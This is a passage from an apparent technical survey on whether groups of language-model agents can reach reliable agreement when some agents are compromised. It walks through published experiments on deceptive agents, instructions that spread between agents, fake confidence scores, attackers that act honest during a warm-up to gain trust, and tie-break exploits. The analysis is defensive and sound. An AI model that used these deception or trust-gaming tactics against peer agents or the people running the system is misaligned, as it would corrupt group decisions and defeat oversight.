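The 3f + 1 bound holds for any f failures, whether or not they have a common cause. Independence matters when a designer argues that more than f agents are very unlikely to fail. In the earlier binomial calculation, where f = 2 and each of seven agents fails independently with probability 0.01, the probability that more than two fail is 0.000034. If all seven run the same model and always fail together, that probability is 0.01, about 300 times as high.

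If only one in a hundred of each agent's failures is shared by the whole group, all seven agents fail together with probability 0.0001, about three times the risk from independent failures. Adding agents doesn't reduce this part of the risk, because a shared failure affects every agent, whether there are seven or 31.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Part of the difference arises because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came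 from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

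For k = 9 judges, this gives about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the number above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may come from doubtful labels. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two replies. The effective number of votes can't simply replace n in the 3f + 1 bound, because the bound depends on how often more than f agents fail at once.

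*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. This probably overstates how many mistakes the models share, because the error is defined as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% on the same questions would have perfectly correlated errors.

### How far mixing models helps

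Retraining the same model does little to make its errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested two judges that differed only in their random training seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24.

Mixing models helps more, but their failures still aren't independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority votes among groups of five programs. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from different models, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs also shared more failures on extreme inputs, such as the largest ones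 permitted, where a backup is most likely to be needed.

Choosing models from different companies isn't a reliable way to find a good mixture. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model were more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends measuring independence directly and repeating the measurement after every model update.

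Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, developed a measure that doesn't require known answers. They compressed two models' replies together with an ordinary compression program, which produces a smaller file if the replies share many patterns. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, using a scale of shared failure where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167, and the most different pairs averaged 0.086. How much the replies differed in meaning made almost no difference. No one has yet tested whether a group chosen by this measure would vote more accurately.

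*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently, using AI coding agents instead of human programmers. The agents produced 48 usable programs, which were tested on a million inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

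Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the original average. Almost all the failures that remained after voting came from one shared mistake. Many programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. At least two of these 18 appear in 31% of all possible groups of three, so those groups failed on the same inputs too. The 18 programs are also more than a third of the 48, so a protocol that needs more than two-thirds of its agents to be correct would lose its guarantee on those inputs.

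### Honest inputs are good inputs

Validity ties the decision to the honest agents' starting values, whether or not those values are correct. If every honest model starts with the same wrong answer, validity requires the group to decide on that answer.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

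Even a unanimous answer can be wrong. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. In the system of Xu and Ounis, a certificate proves only that enough agents signed a verdict, so the verdict can still be wrong.

To find out whether an answer is correct, the group needs outside evidence, such as a measurement, a source document or a test of the program it has written. Even a test can miss a rare shared error. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had first passed a test on 200 random inputs. A test of that size has about an 8% chance of including any of the 419 inputs on which 18 of the programs failed.

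In some systems, the agents don't vote. In a *mixture of agents*, several models answer a question, others read and refine their answers, and a final model writes the reply. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a mixture with three models in the first layer, three in the second and one at the end. On a benchmark of general questions, the mixture's replies beat those of a reference model 49.2% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the final model alone. When one second-layer agent argued for wrong conclusions, the mixture's rate fell to 37.9%, no better than the final model alone.

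One compromised agent in seven is within the 3f + 1 bound, but the bound gives no protection here because the agents don't run an agreement protocol. The final model receives three replies and can adopt whichever is most convincing.

The damage was greater in a reading test. The final model could not see the text, and each of the other agents saw only part of it. One deceptive agent reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Removing that agent along with its part of the text raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, so its false arguments did far more harm than the loss of its text.

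The deceptive agent also did less damage when the others could check its claims. In a version where all six agents could read the whole text, one deceptive agent reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%, though this version also used a different final model.

Wolf and colleagues also tested a filter that sorts the second layer's three replies into two groups by meaning and discards the smaller group. It raised worst-case accuracy from 44% to 82%. But the filter always discards one reply, even if all three are honest. And if two deceptive agents gave replies with the same meaning, those replies would probably form the larger group.

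### Messages cannot change the agent that reads them

In the classical protocols, messages are only data, so a false number can change an honest agent's value but not its program. A language model reads instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a message from a peer can lead it to abandon its task for another. The agent is then compromised, although the attacker never had direct access to it. Xu and Ounis note that such instructions can pass from agent to agent and compromise a whole workflow.

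The mixture experiments measured something similar with false claims instead of instructions. Wolf and colleagues placed three deceptive agents in the first layer. The agents in the second layer were all truthful, had the full text and knew the correct answer, and the final model read only their replies. It still answered just 23.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.2% when it guessed without the text or any replies and 97.4% when all the agents were truthful.

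The truthful agents must have passed on much of the deception. When the three deceptive agents were in the second layer instead, where the final model read their replies directly, accuracy was 64.2%. In that layer, the deceptive agents had read truthful replies first, which apparently made their arguments less effective. These experiments used models from 2024, so newer models may be harder to mislead.

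The mobile faults described earlier can also reach many agents, but an attacker that already controls f agents has to leave one before taking over another. An instruction that spreads through messages has no such limit, because an agent stays compromised after passing it on.

Suppose seven agents run a protocol that tolerates two compromised agents (f = 2), and one is compromised at the start. In each round every agent sends a message to every other, and each message from a compromised agent has a 10% chance of compromising its reader. The probability that more than two agents are compromised is then 11% after one round, 41% after two and 64% after three. The oral-messages algorithm needs three rounds for f = 2, so more than two agents would probably be compromised by the time it finished.

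The safest way to restore the assumption is to keep peers' text away from the model. If agents may send only a number or a choice from a fixed list, the code can reject anything else, so a peer's instructions can't reach the model. But this also stops the agents from learning from one another's arguments, and that learning may be why the designer wanted several of them.

Restarting an agent with an empty conversation also removes any malicious instruction in the old one, much as proactive recovery restores a server from a clean copy. But the agent can be compromised again if it rereads the message that contained the instruction. Neither measure helps if all the agents read the same poisoned document before they start, because they may then all be compromised at once.

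### Identities are fixed and costly

Every bound on f assumes that an attacker cannot create agents at will. This is reasonable for a fixed set of registered servers, but someone who can run one language-model agent can usually run a hundred copies, each with its own name and signing key, for little more than the cost of computing. Signatures don't expose the copies because they can't show whether two keys belong to the same owner. Berdoz and colleagues excluded this problem from their number game by assuming that attackers could not forge identities.

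An attacker needs half as many false identities as there are honest agents to violate the 3f + 1 bound. With 100 honest agents, 50 false identities make a group of 150, but tolerating 50 compromised agents requires 151. The radio profiles described earlier can reveal that one device is posing as several, but internet messages don't carry such a signal.

A designer can restore the assumption by closing the membership. An operator checks who owns each agent and issues one key per owner, so running extra copies of an agent doesn't give its owner extra votes. This doesn't make the votes independent, because ten companies with legitimate keys may all run the same model.

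Copying can also make an honest agent look like an attacker. Suppose an operator restarts an agent from a saved state while the original is still running. Both copies hold the same key, and because their replies are sampled, they may sign different votes in the same round, which the other agents would see as equivocation. A tamper-proof message counter like the one Pan and Potop-Butucaru use would prevent this, but only if both copies have to use the same counter.

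## Do filters and votes restore agreement among language-model agents?

Code can protect a language-model agent by removing some of its incoming messages before the model reads them. If the messages are numbers, the trimming filter described earlier can do this. Text answers and arguments have no highest or lowest value, so a filter for them needs another way to decide what to discard.

### Trimming the numbers a model reads

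Anand and Pappas added trimming to their number game, in which 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B try to end on the same whole number. In each round, code removes the f lowest and f highest proposals, and the model reads only the rest. The model then proposes its next number as before. The table gives the percentage of fully connected groups that agreed when f equalled the true number of attackers:

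| Temperature | 2 attackers, unfiltered | 2 attackers, filtered | 4 attackers, unfiltered | 4 attackers, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%, and one out of ten with a rate as high as about 40%. These ranges don't overlap, so the improvement from 10% to 100% is unlikely to be noise.

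In the main experiment, with 30 runs for each number of attackers, filtered groups agreed almost every time. The 3f + 1 bound allows at most seven attackers for 15 honest agents, but the groups still agreed almost every time with more than seven. This doesn't contradict the bound, because these attackers had to send everyone the same number.

The filter also worked when f was higher than the number of attackers. With f fixed at 6, all ten groups reached agreement at each attacker count tested (zero, two and four), compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of unfiltered groups. The filter seemed to help even with no attackers, when it could discard only honest proposals, although the difference between six and ten successes could be partly chance. With 15 agents and f = 6, only the two or three middle numbers remain, so all the models read nearly the same short list. The filter may help by making the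 choice easier as well as by removing attacks.

These agents could have agreed without a language model, so the experiment is more interesting as tentative evidence that filters might also help on tasks that need one.

The attackers were easy to filter out because they were instructed to propose numbers near the top or bottom of the range, which trimming is designed to remove, and they did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by staying inside the honest range. Suppose the honest agents propose 24, 25 and 26, and an attacker alternates between 24 and 26. The filter may leave both numbers in, and they might be enough to keep the models from settling on one number. The trimming theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that a fixed averaging rule follows the filter. Here a model chooses the next number and may even pick one that isn't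 on its list.

In a dense network with some links missing, where each agent trimmed only its neighbours' numbers, the filter made little difference. With up to four attackers, filtered groups did at least as well as unfiltered ones, which already agreed often. Anand and Pappas suggest that filtering adds less when the network is already robust. But that doesn't explain why it helped so much in the fully connected network, which is at least as robust as any network of the same size. Perhaps the models work better with a shorter list of proposals.

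### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

To trim answers instead of numbers, an agent needs a score for each answer. An attacker may be able to influence that score, so it matters who computes it.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, use the sender's confidence in its own answer. Their method, CP-WBFT (short for confidence-probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), has three steps:

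1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent compares its score with its neighbours' scores and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour.
3. The system chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

The score comes from one of two probes. The first prompts the model to state its confidence along with its answer. The second applies a classifier to the model's internal activations while it writes. Zheng and colleagues trained this classifier on answers labelled right or wrong, and it was correct about 85% of the time on maths questions.

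Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT works with six malicious agents out of seven. With the second probe and a fully connected network, the share of agents holding the right answer rose from 14% (one in seven) to 100% on both maths and safety questions. The 3f + 1 bound requires 19 agents to tolerate six compromised ones, and even signed protocols need an honest majority when every agent has its own starting value.

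However, the "malicious" agents in these tests are only weaker models, such as Llama 3 beside an honest Llama 3.1, or GPT-3.5 Turbo beside GPT-4o mini. They receive the same prompts as the honest agents, follow the protocol and do not falsify their confidence. The attack strategies that Zheng and colleagues list specify only where the weaker models are placed in the network. Under the definitions behind the 3f + 1 bound, these models are honest agents with wrong starting values. The tests therefore include no compromised agents, and their result neither supports nor contradicts the bound.

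The choice of questions also favours the method. Zheng and colleagues picked ten per task so that the stronger model would usually be right and the weaker one wrong. With the first probe, the gap between the two models' accuracy was much smaller. In the fully connected maths group, 70% of answers were already right before the agents communicated. The one stronger agent accounts for at most 14 percentage points of this, so the six "malicious" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time.

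The method can overrule six agents because the number of agents supporting an answer has little effect on the result. Suppose six agents answer 12 with confidence 0.90, and the seventh answers 15 with confidence 0.95. In a fully connected network, all six switch to 15. This corrects six mistakes if the seventh agent is honest and right, but it also lets an attacker overturn six correct answers by reporting a made-up confidence of 0.95.

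Stating confidence doesn't always help, even when agents do so truthfully. On the safety questions, agents had to recognise that requests such as one for Minnie Mouse's home address are harmless. When models stated their own confidence, accuracy in the fully connected group rose only from 26% to 30%. In a star-shaped network with a weaker model at the centre, accuracy fell from 17% to 4%.

Zheng and colleagues also report 100% accuracy for the group's final answer in networks where few agents held that answer. In the star with a weaker model at the centre, only two of the seven agents (29%) ended with the right answer, as we would expect if the stronger agent convinced only its direct neighbour. The agents had not agreed, so something had to collect all their answers and scores and choose the group's answer. An attacker that controlled this collector could choose the result.

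### When attackers lie about their confidence

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that a Byzantine agent can report any confidence it likes. They tested CP-WBFT against attackers that always claim a confidence of 1.0, and compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which the receiver computes the score. Each agent does the following:

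1. It answers the question, then asks its own model to rate that answer between 0 and 1.
2. It exchanges answers with its neighbours.
3. It rates each answer it receives, using a prompt that tells the model to solve the problem independently first.
4. Among the neighbours whose answers score lower than its own, it discards up to f with the lowest scores.
5. It shows its model the remaining answers with their scores, and the model keeps or revises its own answer.

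Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose f = 2, and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. It discards the answers scored 0.5 and 0.2 and keeps the others.

In most tests, four agents ran a stronger model, two ran a weaker one and one was an attacker. In the HMMT test, four agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and three were attackers. The table shows the accuracy of the stronger agents in fully connected networks before and after six rounds:

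| Questions | Stronger model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition maths problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025, a maths contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025, a maths contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A single dishonest agent ruined CP-WBFT on the first three sets, although the method had appeared to withstand six "malicious" agents out of seven. Having the receiver compute the scores prevented most of this damage.

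The stronger agents still lost some accuracy in every row. On the HMMT problems, they were right every time before they exchanged messages, so they would have scored higher without the exchange. The exchange was more useful for smaller models. On a set of 500 maths problems, it raised the accuracy of the stronger model, Qwen3-4B, from 68% to 72% and that of the weaker one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 42% to 55%.

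Lee and colleagues measured accuracy and did not report how often the honest agents agreed, but their figures give an upper limit on agreement. On the 100 competition problems, the stronger agents ended at 78% accuracy and the weaker honest ones at 34%. When all the honest agents have the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, so the 44-point gap means they agreed on at most 56% of the problems.

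### What the filter guarantees

The network condition for Self-Anchored Consensus comes from trimming methods. Lee and colleagues prove that in an (f + 1)-robust network, every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. The proof assumes at most f unreliable neighbours, counting honest agents that run weak models as unreliable.

This is a weaker guarantee than trimming gives for numbers. Trimming removes values at both ends, so whatever remains lies within the honest range. The new filter removes only low scores, so it never discards a false answer that the receiver's model scores above every honest one.

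Lee and colleagues also show that after every agent has discarded messages from up to f neighbours, information from at least one agent can still reach all the others. They conclude that the reliable agents stay connected to one another, but this follows only if the discarded messages are the unreliable ones. In a fully connected network of four honest agents and three attackers, each honest agent has three honest neighbours. With f = 3, it could discard all three of their messages and keep those from every attacker. The one agent whose information still reaches all the others could then be an attacker.

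The experiments tested this weakness only lightly. The attackers sent answers that a weak model had given to *different* questions, so a model that solved the problem itself could easily detect the errors. A plausible wrong answer to the right question would be a harder test. Because the receiver's model has to read an answer to rate it, an attacker might also add text telling the model to give that answer a high score.

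Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attack and groups of only seven or nine agents. They also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and so keep its own wrong answer. With scoring, seven agents need 91 model calls for six rounds on one question, whereas answering separately takes seven.

### A panel of judges

Scores can also come from agents that do not submit answers themselves. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) divides the agents into workers, which write answers, and evaluators, which score them. The system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Jo and Park argue that when leaders propose one answer at a time, several malicious leaders in a row can cause long delays, and a quorum may accept a mediocre answer when a better one exists.

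All workers answer the question at the same time. Each evaluator then gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for problems such as invented facts, faulty logic and failure to follow the question. Workers and evaluators send their messages by *reliable broadcast*, a protocol that ensures all honest recipients get the same message from each sender.

Each evaluator combines the scores for an answer by taking their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

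$$s_i=\arg\min_{z}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert z-A_i^k\rVert$$

Here m is the number of evaluators, and $A_i^k$ is the list of five scores that evaluator k gave answer i. If each evaluator gave one score instead of five, the combined score would be the ordinary median. A minority of false scores can therefore shift the result only by a limited amount, whereas a single extreme score can shift an average a long way. The answer with the best combined score wins.

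The honest evaluators agree on the winner because they all have the same scores and run the same calculation. Their agreement requires a network with known limits on delay, but it doesn't depend on how well the models judge. Jo and Park also assume that most workers and most evaluators are honest.

The quality of the winning answer depends on the models. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo and Park report 64 for a protocol that requires two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one that requires a simple majority, but they did not run either protocol. They assumed that the leader always proposed one of the worst answers that could still win enough votes. With nine workers, these would be the fourth- and fifth-best answers. The comparison shows that the evaluators' rankings contain useful information, but it exaggerates how badly a typical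 leader would do.

The speed comparison has a similar limitation. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds per request regardless of the number of attackers, while the simulated protocols with leaders slowed steadily as that number grew. But Jo and Park assumed that all the attackers became leader one after another.

Jo and Park tested the panel itself on one question by adding dishonest evaluators to eight honest ones. The dishonest evaluators gave full marks to a malicious worker's answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators but failed with seven, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest.

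The ordinary median would have handled the seventh. Each evaluator's five scores add up to a total out of 100. An honest answer gets seven totals of 0 and eight honest totals, so its median is the lowest honest total. The malicious answer gets seven totals of 100 instead, so its median is the highest honest total. Based on the published scores, the two best honest answers, both correct, would each have received 66, and the malicious answer 39.

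The geometric median probably failed because the dishonest evaluators gave identical scores, which all pull the result towards the same point. The honest evaluators spread their marks differently across the five criteria, so their scores partly cancel one another out. Jo and Park warn more generally that large differences between honest evaluators leave room for attackers, and suggest letting the evaluators debate first to reduce these differences.

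The malicious answers were also easy to recognise, because Jo and Park made them by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random. Even so, the evaluators ranked one wrong answer above a correct one. With three to six dishonest evaluators, some honest answers fell below the malicious one.

### Why certifying reasons covers no extra cases

A group may also need a record of the reasons for its decision. The system built by Xu, Ounis and colleagues can certify those reasons along with the verdict. If at least 2f + 1 agents give the same verdict for similar reasons, the system combines their reasons into a vector and includes it in what the agents sign. If the reasons differ too much, it can still certify the verdict alone.

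Xu and colleagues proved that comparing agents' reasons cannot decide cases that are too close for a simple count, if the system must guarantee that the certified verdict is the one most honest agents support, or at least the most common one among them.

For the verdict alone, the guarantee requires the winning verdict to lead the next one by more than f votes. The attackers have only f votes, so a larger lead must include some honest support. For the reasons, it requires more than (n + f)/2 agents with the same verdict and similar reasons. But then fewer than (n − f)/2 agents are left for all other verdicts, so the lead is more than

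$$\frac{n+f}{2}-\frac{n-f}{2}=f$$

Therefore, whenever the system can certify the reasons with this guarantee, it could also have certified the verdict by counting votes.

A verdict can be certified even when the reasons for it can't. With ten agents and f = 2, certifying the reasons takes a group of at least seven agents. If the vote is six to three to one, the lead of three is enough to certify the verdict, but the largest group has only six agents.

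Xu and colleagues also tested both rules on 50 claims about the climate, with eight honest agents and two attackers running GPT-4o mini. With the guarantee in force, a system that used only verdicts reached a decision on 72% of claims. The full system decided the same claims but could certify reasons for only 34%.

### Why bad reasons get through

Certifying reasons would still be useful if it kept bad reasons out of the record. To test this, Xu and colleagues had attackers give misleading reasons while supporting the most common honest verdict and citing real evidence. Some attackers changed the scope of a claim, for example by widening a time span or replacing "some" with "all". Others gave arguments that the evidence didn't support.

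The system accepts reasons whose vectors lie within 0.65 radians of a central text. In a pilot with ten claims, all 20 attacks that changed the scope entered the certified group, as did 15 of the 20 that replaced the argument. Every certified summary in the pilot included misleading reasons.

Part of this happened because the program was looser than the definition. It accepted any chain of texts in which each lay within 0.65 radians of another, even if the ends of the chain were further apart. But correcting this would not have stopped most of the scope changes, because 90% of these attacks lay within 0.65 radians of the honest centre when attackers imitated the honest agents' style.

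The larger problem is that honest texts vary more than the attacks do. To keep 90% of honest texts, the limit would have to rise from 0.65 to 0.992 radians, which would let through the typical attack of every kind tested.

Xu and colleagues conclude that no filter based on meaning can work for agents whose honest texts vary this much, but their own results suggest that a simpler filter based on shared words can do better. It lists the words that more than half of the other agents used and flags a text that shares few of them. In a larger test with 200 attacks, with 5% of honest texts wrongly flagged, the word filter caught 38% to 80% of attacks, depending on the kind, and the vector method caught at most 8%. These attacks often consist of small changes in wording, which sentence vectors are meant to ignore.

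Comparing words also gives the same result on every computer. This matters because the agents must sign identical data, and vectors computed on different machines can differ in the last decimal places. But an attacker could copy the honest agents' words and rearrange them to mean something else. Xu and colleagues did not test this attack.

Even when the record contains misleading reasons, the certified vector can help someone who later has the certificate but not the original texts. Xu and colleagues tested whether it could expose false accounts of the agents' reasons, and it caught 21% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint can't do this, because even a faithful paraphrase produces a completely different fingerprint.

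### Changing what agents may write

To test the stricter output format mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues gave agents eight claims and compared free text of up to 120 words, a form with fixed fields, and answers of at most six words. The table gives distances in radians from the honest centre:

| Format | Median honest text | Distance that 90% of honest texts stay within | Median attack |
|---|---|---|---|
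| Free text | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
| Fixed fields | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
| Short answers | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

The typical attack lies just inside the range that contains 90% of honest texts when agents write free text, but well outside it when they give short answers, even though the attacks hardly moved.

The twentyfold reduction applies only to the median honest text. The distance that contains 90% of honest texts fell by about a third, so some honest answers still stood out. The attacks in this test were also cruder than those in the pilot, and there were only 16 for each format.

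When most honest answers are nearly identical, code can compare them directly, as it does with numbers or fixed choices, so the system no longer needs vectors to recognise agreement. But these short answers contain much less of the agents' reasoning, and including that reasoning was the purpose of certifying more than the verdict.

### Winning through the tie-break

Attackers can exploit the rules around a vote, as Xu and colleagues found with the tie-break in their own system. Two attackers sided with three honest agents against the other five, which tied the vote five to five, and the published tie-break rule favoured the attackers' side.

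The system required one verdict to lead by at least one vote, but only when it certified a verdict without reasons. It always tried to certify the reasons first, and that step did not check the lead. The attackers therefore needed only a tie, which took two agents, whereas outvoting the five would have taken three. Two of the five agents whose reasons the system certified were also attackers.

Xu and colleagues fixed the flaw by applying the check in both cases. In their tests, the repaired system never certified a verdict that differed from the honest agents' most common one, but requiring a lead of only one vote doesn't guarantee this. Suppose four honest agents find the evidence insufficient, three think it supports the claim and one thinks it refutes the claim. If both attackers also vote "supports", that verdict wins five votes to four, which is enough for a certificate.

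Requiring a lead of three would prevent this, but the system would then decide only 72% of claims instead of 88%, or 64% instead of 92% if the attackers can read the honest agents' verdicts before voting.

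## Can language-model agents learn which of their peers to trust?

Most of the filters and votes in the previous section judge the answers to each question separately, ignoring whether an agent lied on earlier ones. In several recent systems, language-model agents instead try to collect evidence about each peer over time, as the trusted-neighbourhood algorithm does with radio signals.

### What a trust score must provide

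The proofs of Akgün and colleagues need scores that have the same average for all honest agents and a lower average under attack. They also need fresh evidence in each round from a source that the sender can't forge.

Scores for language-model agents can lack any of these properties. An honest agent that runs a weaker model makes more mistakes, so its average score is lower even though it never attacks. A judge model may also score one honest agent 0.1 too low every time because of that agent's writing style, and averaging a hundred such scores does not remove the error. If the score depends only on the text of a message, the attacker can choose the text to get a good score.

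### How far one stubborn agent pulls the others

The weight that agents give a dishonest peer matters less if they also hold on to their own views. The *Friedkin–Johnsen model*, published in 1990, adds this to the DeGroot update. Each agent mixes its neighbours' views with its own current view and the view it started with:

$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t)+(1-\alpha_i)\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Big]$$

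Here $s_i$ is agent i's starting view and $b_i(t)$ is its view after t rounds. Its stubbornness $\gamma_i$ is the weight it gives its starting view. $\alpha_i$ sets how much of the remaining weight goes to its current view, and the trust weights $w_{ij}$ divide what is left among its neighbours.

In the earlier four-agent example, the honest agents start at 10, 20 and 30, and the attacker always sends 50. If each honest agent gives the four current values equal weight, the model predicts these final values:

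| Stubbornness of honest agents | Their final values |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 50, 50 |
| 0.2 | 33, 35, 37 |
| 0.5 | 21, 26, 31 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30 |

Stubbornness weakens the attacker's influence, but it also keeps the honest agents from agreeing. With a stubbornness of 0.5, they would end at 15, 20 and 25 even with no attacker in the network.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, used this model to calculate an attacker's share of the group's average final view. They compared fully connected groups with star networks, in which every agent communicates only with a central hub. Suppose that, once views have settled, each honest agent's view is 20% its own starting view and 80% what it takes from its peers, whom it weights equally. According to their formulas, the attacker's share is:

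| Attacker's position | 6 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 83% | 80% |
| Fully connected network | 54% | 5% |
| Edge of a star | 40% | 3% |

Adding honest agents therefore dilutes an attacker's influence unless the attacker is the hub, where everyone else still hears only from it.

Abedini and colleagues then tested the model on groups of four, six or eight language-model agents, one of them an attacker. They used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. The agents answered 100 multiple-choice questions from a set on common sense and 100 from a set on choosing software tools. In each round, every agent reported a probability for each answer. The attacker had instructions to defend a specific wrong answer for ten rounds.

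Abedini and colleagues fitted the formula's parameters to the agents' reported probabilities afterwards; the agents didn't use the formula themselves. The fitted model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in those probabilities, depending on the language model and question set. When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. Predicting no further change might also have done well, because views usually settled within ten rounds.

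In groups of six, attackers at the hub of a star network turned 65% of honest agents' answers from right to wrong, compared with 33% in fully connected networks and 24% from the edge of a star. This matched the predicted order. These figures cover only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly when no attacker was present.

### Trust weights from questions with known answers

The model explains why giving the attacker less weight helps, but not how agents can find out whose weight to lower. Abedini and colleagues let the system's owner identify the attacker by mixing in questions whose answers the owner already knows.

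In the *warm-up* version, each agent answers ten such questions before the real task starts. Its trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right receives 0.64. The weights then stay fixed. Another version starts every agent at a weight of 0.5 and updates the weights using a random 20% of the real questions. A third combines the two. In all versions, the system prints each sender's weight beside its message and tells the receiving model to follow the answer with the most trust behind it.

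They also tested an attacker that answers correctly during the warm-up and then attacks. The table gives the percentage of honest answers that the attacker turned from right to wrong, averaged over the three network positions and both question sets:

| Model | No trust weights | Warm-up | Random checks | Warm-up, attacker behaves well first | Warm-up and random checks, attacker behaves well first |
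|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49 | 21 | 35 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 5 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 46 | 17 |

Trust weights helped against an attacker that never changed its behaviour, except that random checks alone made MiniMax-M2.5 more vulnerable. But when the attacker behaved well during the warm-up, fixed weights were far worse than no weights. With GPT-OSS-120B, they raised the attacker's success rate from 9% to 95%.

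Adding up the trust weights may not explain this. In a fully connected group of six, an honest agent hears from four honest peers and the attacker. If those peers scored 80% in the warm-up, their combined trust is 2.56, compared with 1 for an attacker that got everything right, so adding up the trust behind each answer would favour the honest peers whenever they agreed. Yet an average of 95% over three network positions means at least 85% in the fully connected network. Perhaps the models followed the single most trusted agent instead of adding up the weights, which code could do reliably.

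Random checks after the warm-up reduced the damage for every model. Abedini and colleagues conclude that their defence holds against this attacker, but only Ministral and Qwen3 did better with it than with no trust weights. With the other three models, the trust weights still helped the attacker.

The checks also have a loophole because they score only an agent's first answer to each question, before the discussion begins. An attacker could answer correctly at first, then argue for a wrong answer in later rounds, and the update rule would never lower its weight.

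As with radio signals, an attacker that rarely lies is hard to identify. If honest agents get 80% of questions right, an equally capable attacker that lies on one question in ten will average only 1.6 more mistakes than an honest agent over 20 checked questions. This is less than the typical variation from chance, about 1.8 mistakes.

Known answers give the owner evidence that a persuasive message cannot alter. In these experiments, all agents in a group ran models of equal ability, so the honest ones should have had similar averages. In a group of mixed ability, the weaker honest models would lose trust along with the attackers.

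### Scores from a model's attention

A system that scores the text itself doesn't need known answers. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, compute scores from a language model's *attention weights*, which describe how strongly the model draws on each part of a text while processing it. Their method, A-Trust, works as follows:

1. A separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B reads each message together with the task and the earlier messages.
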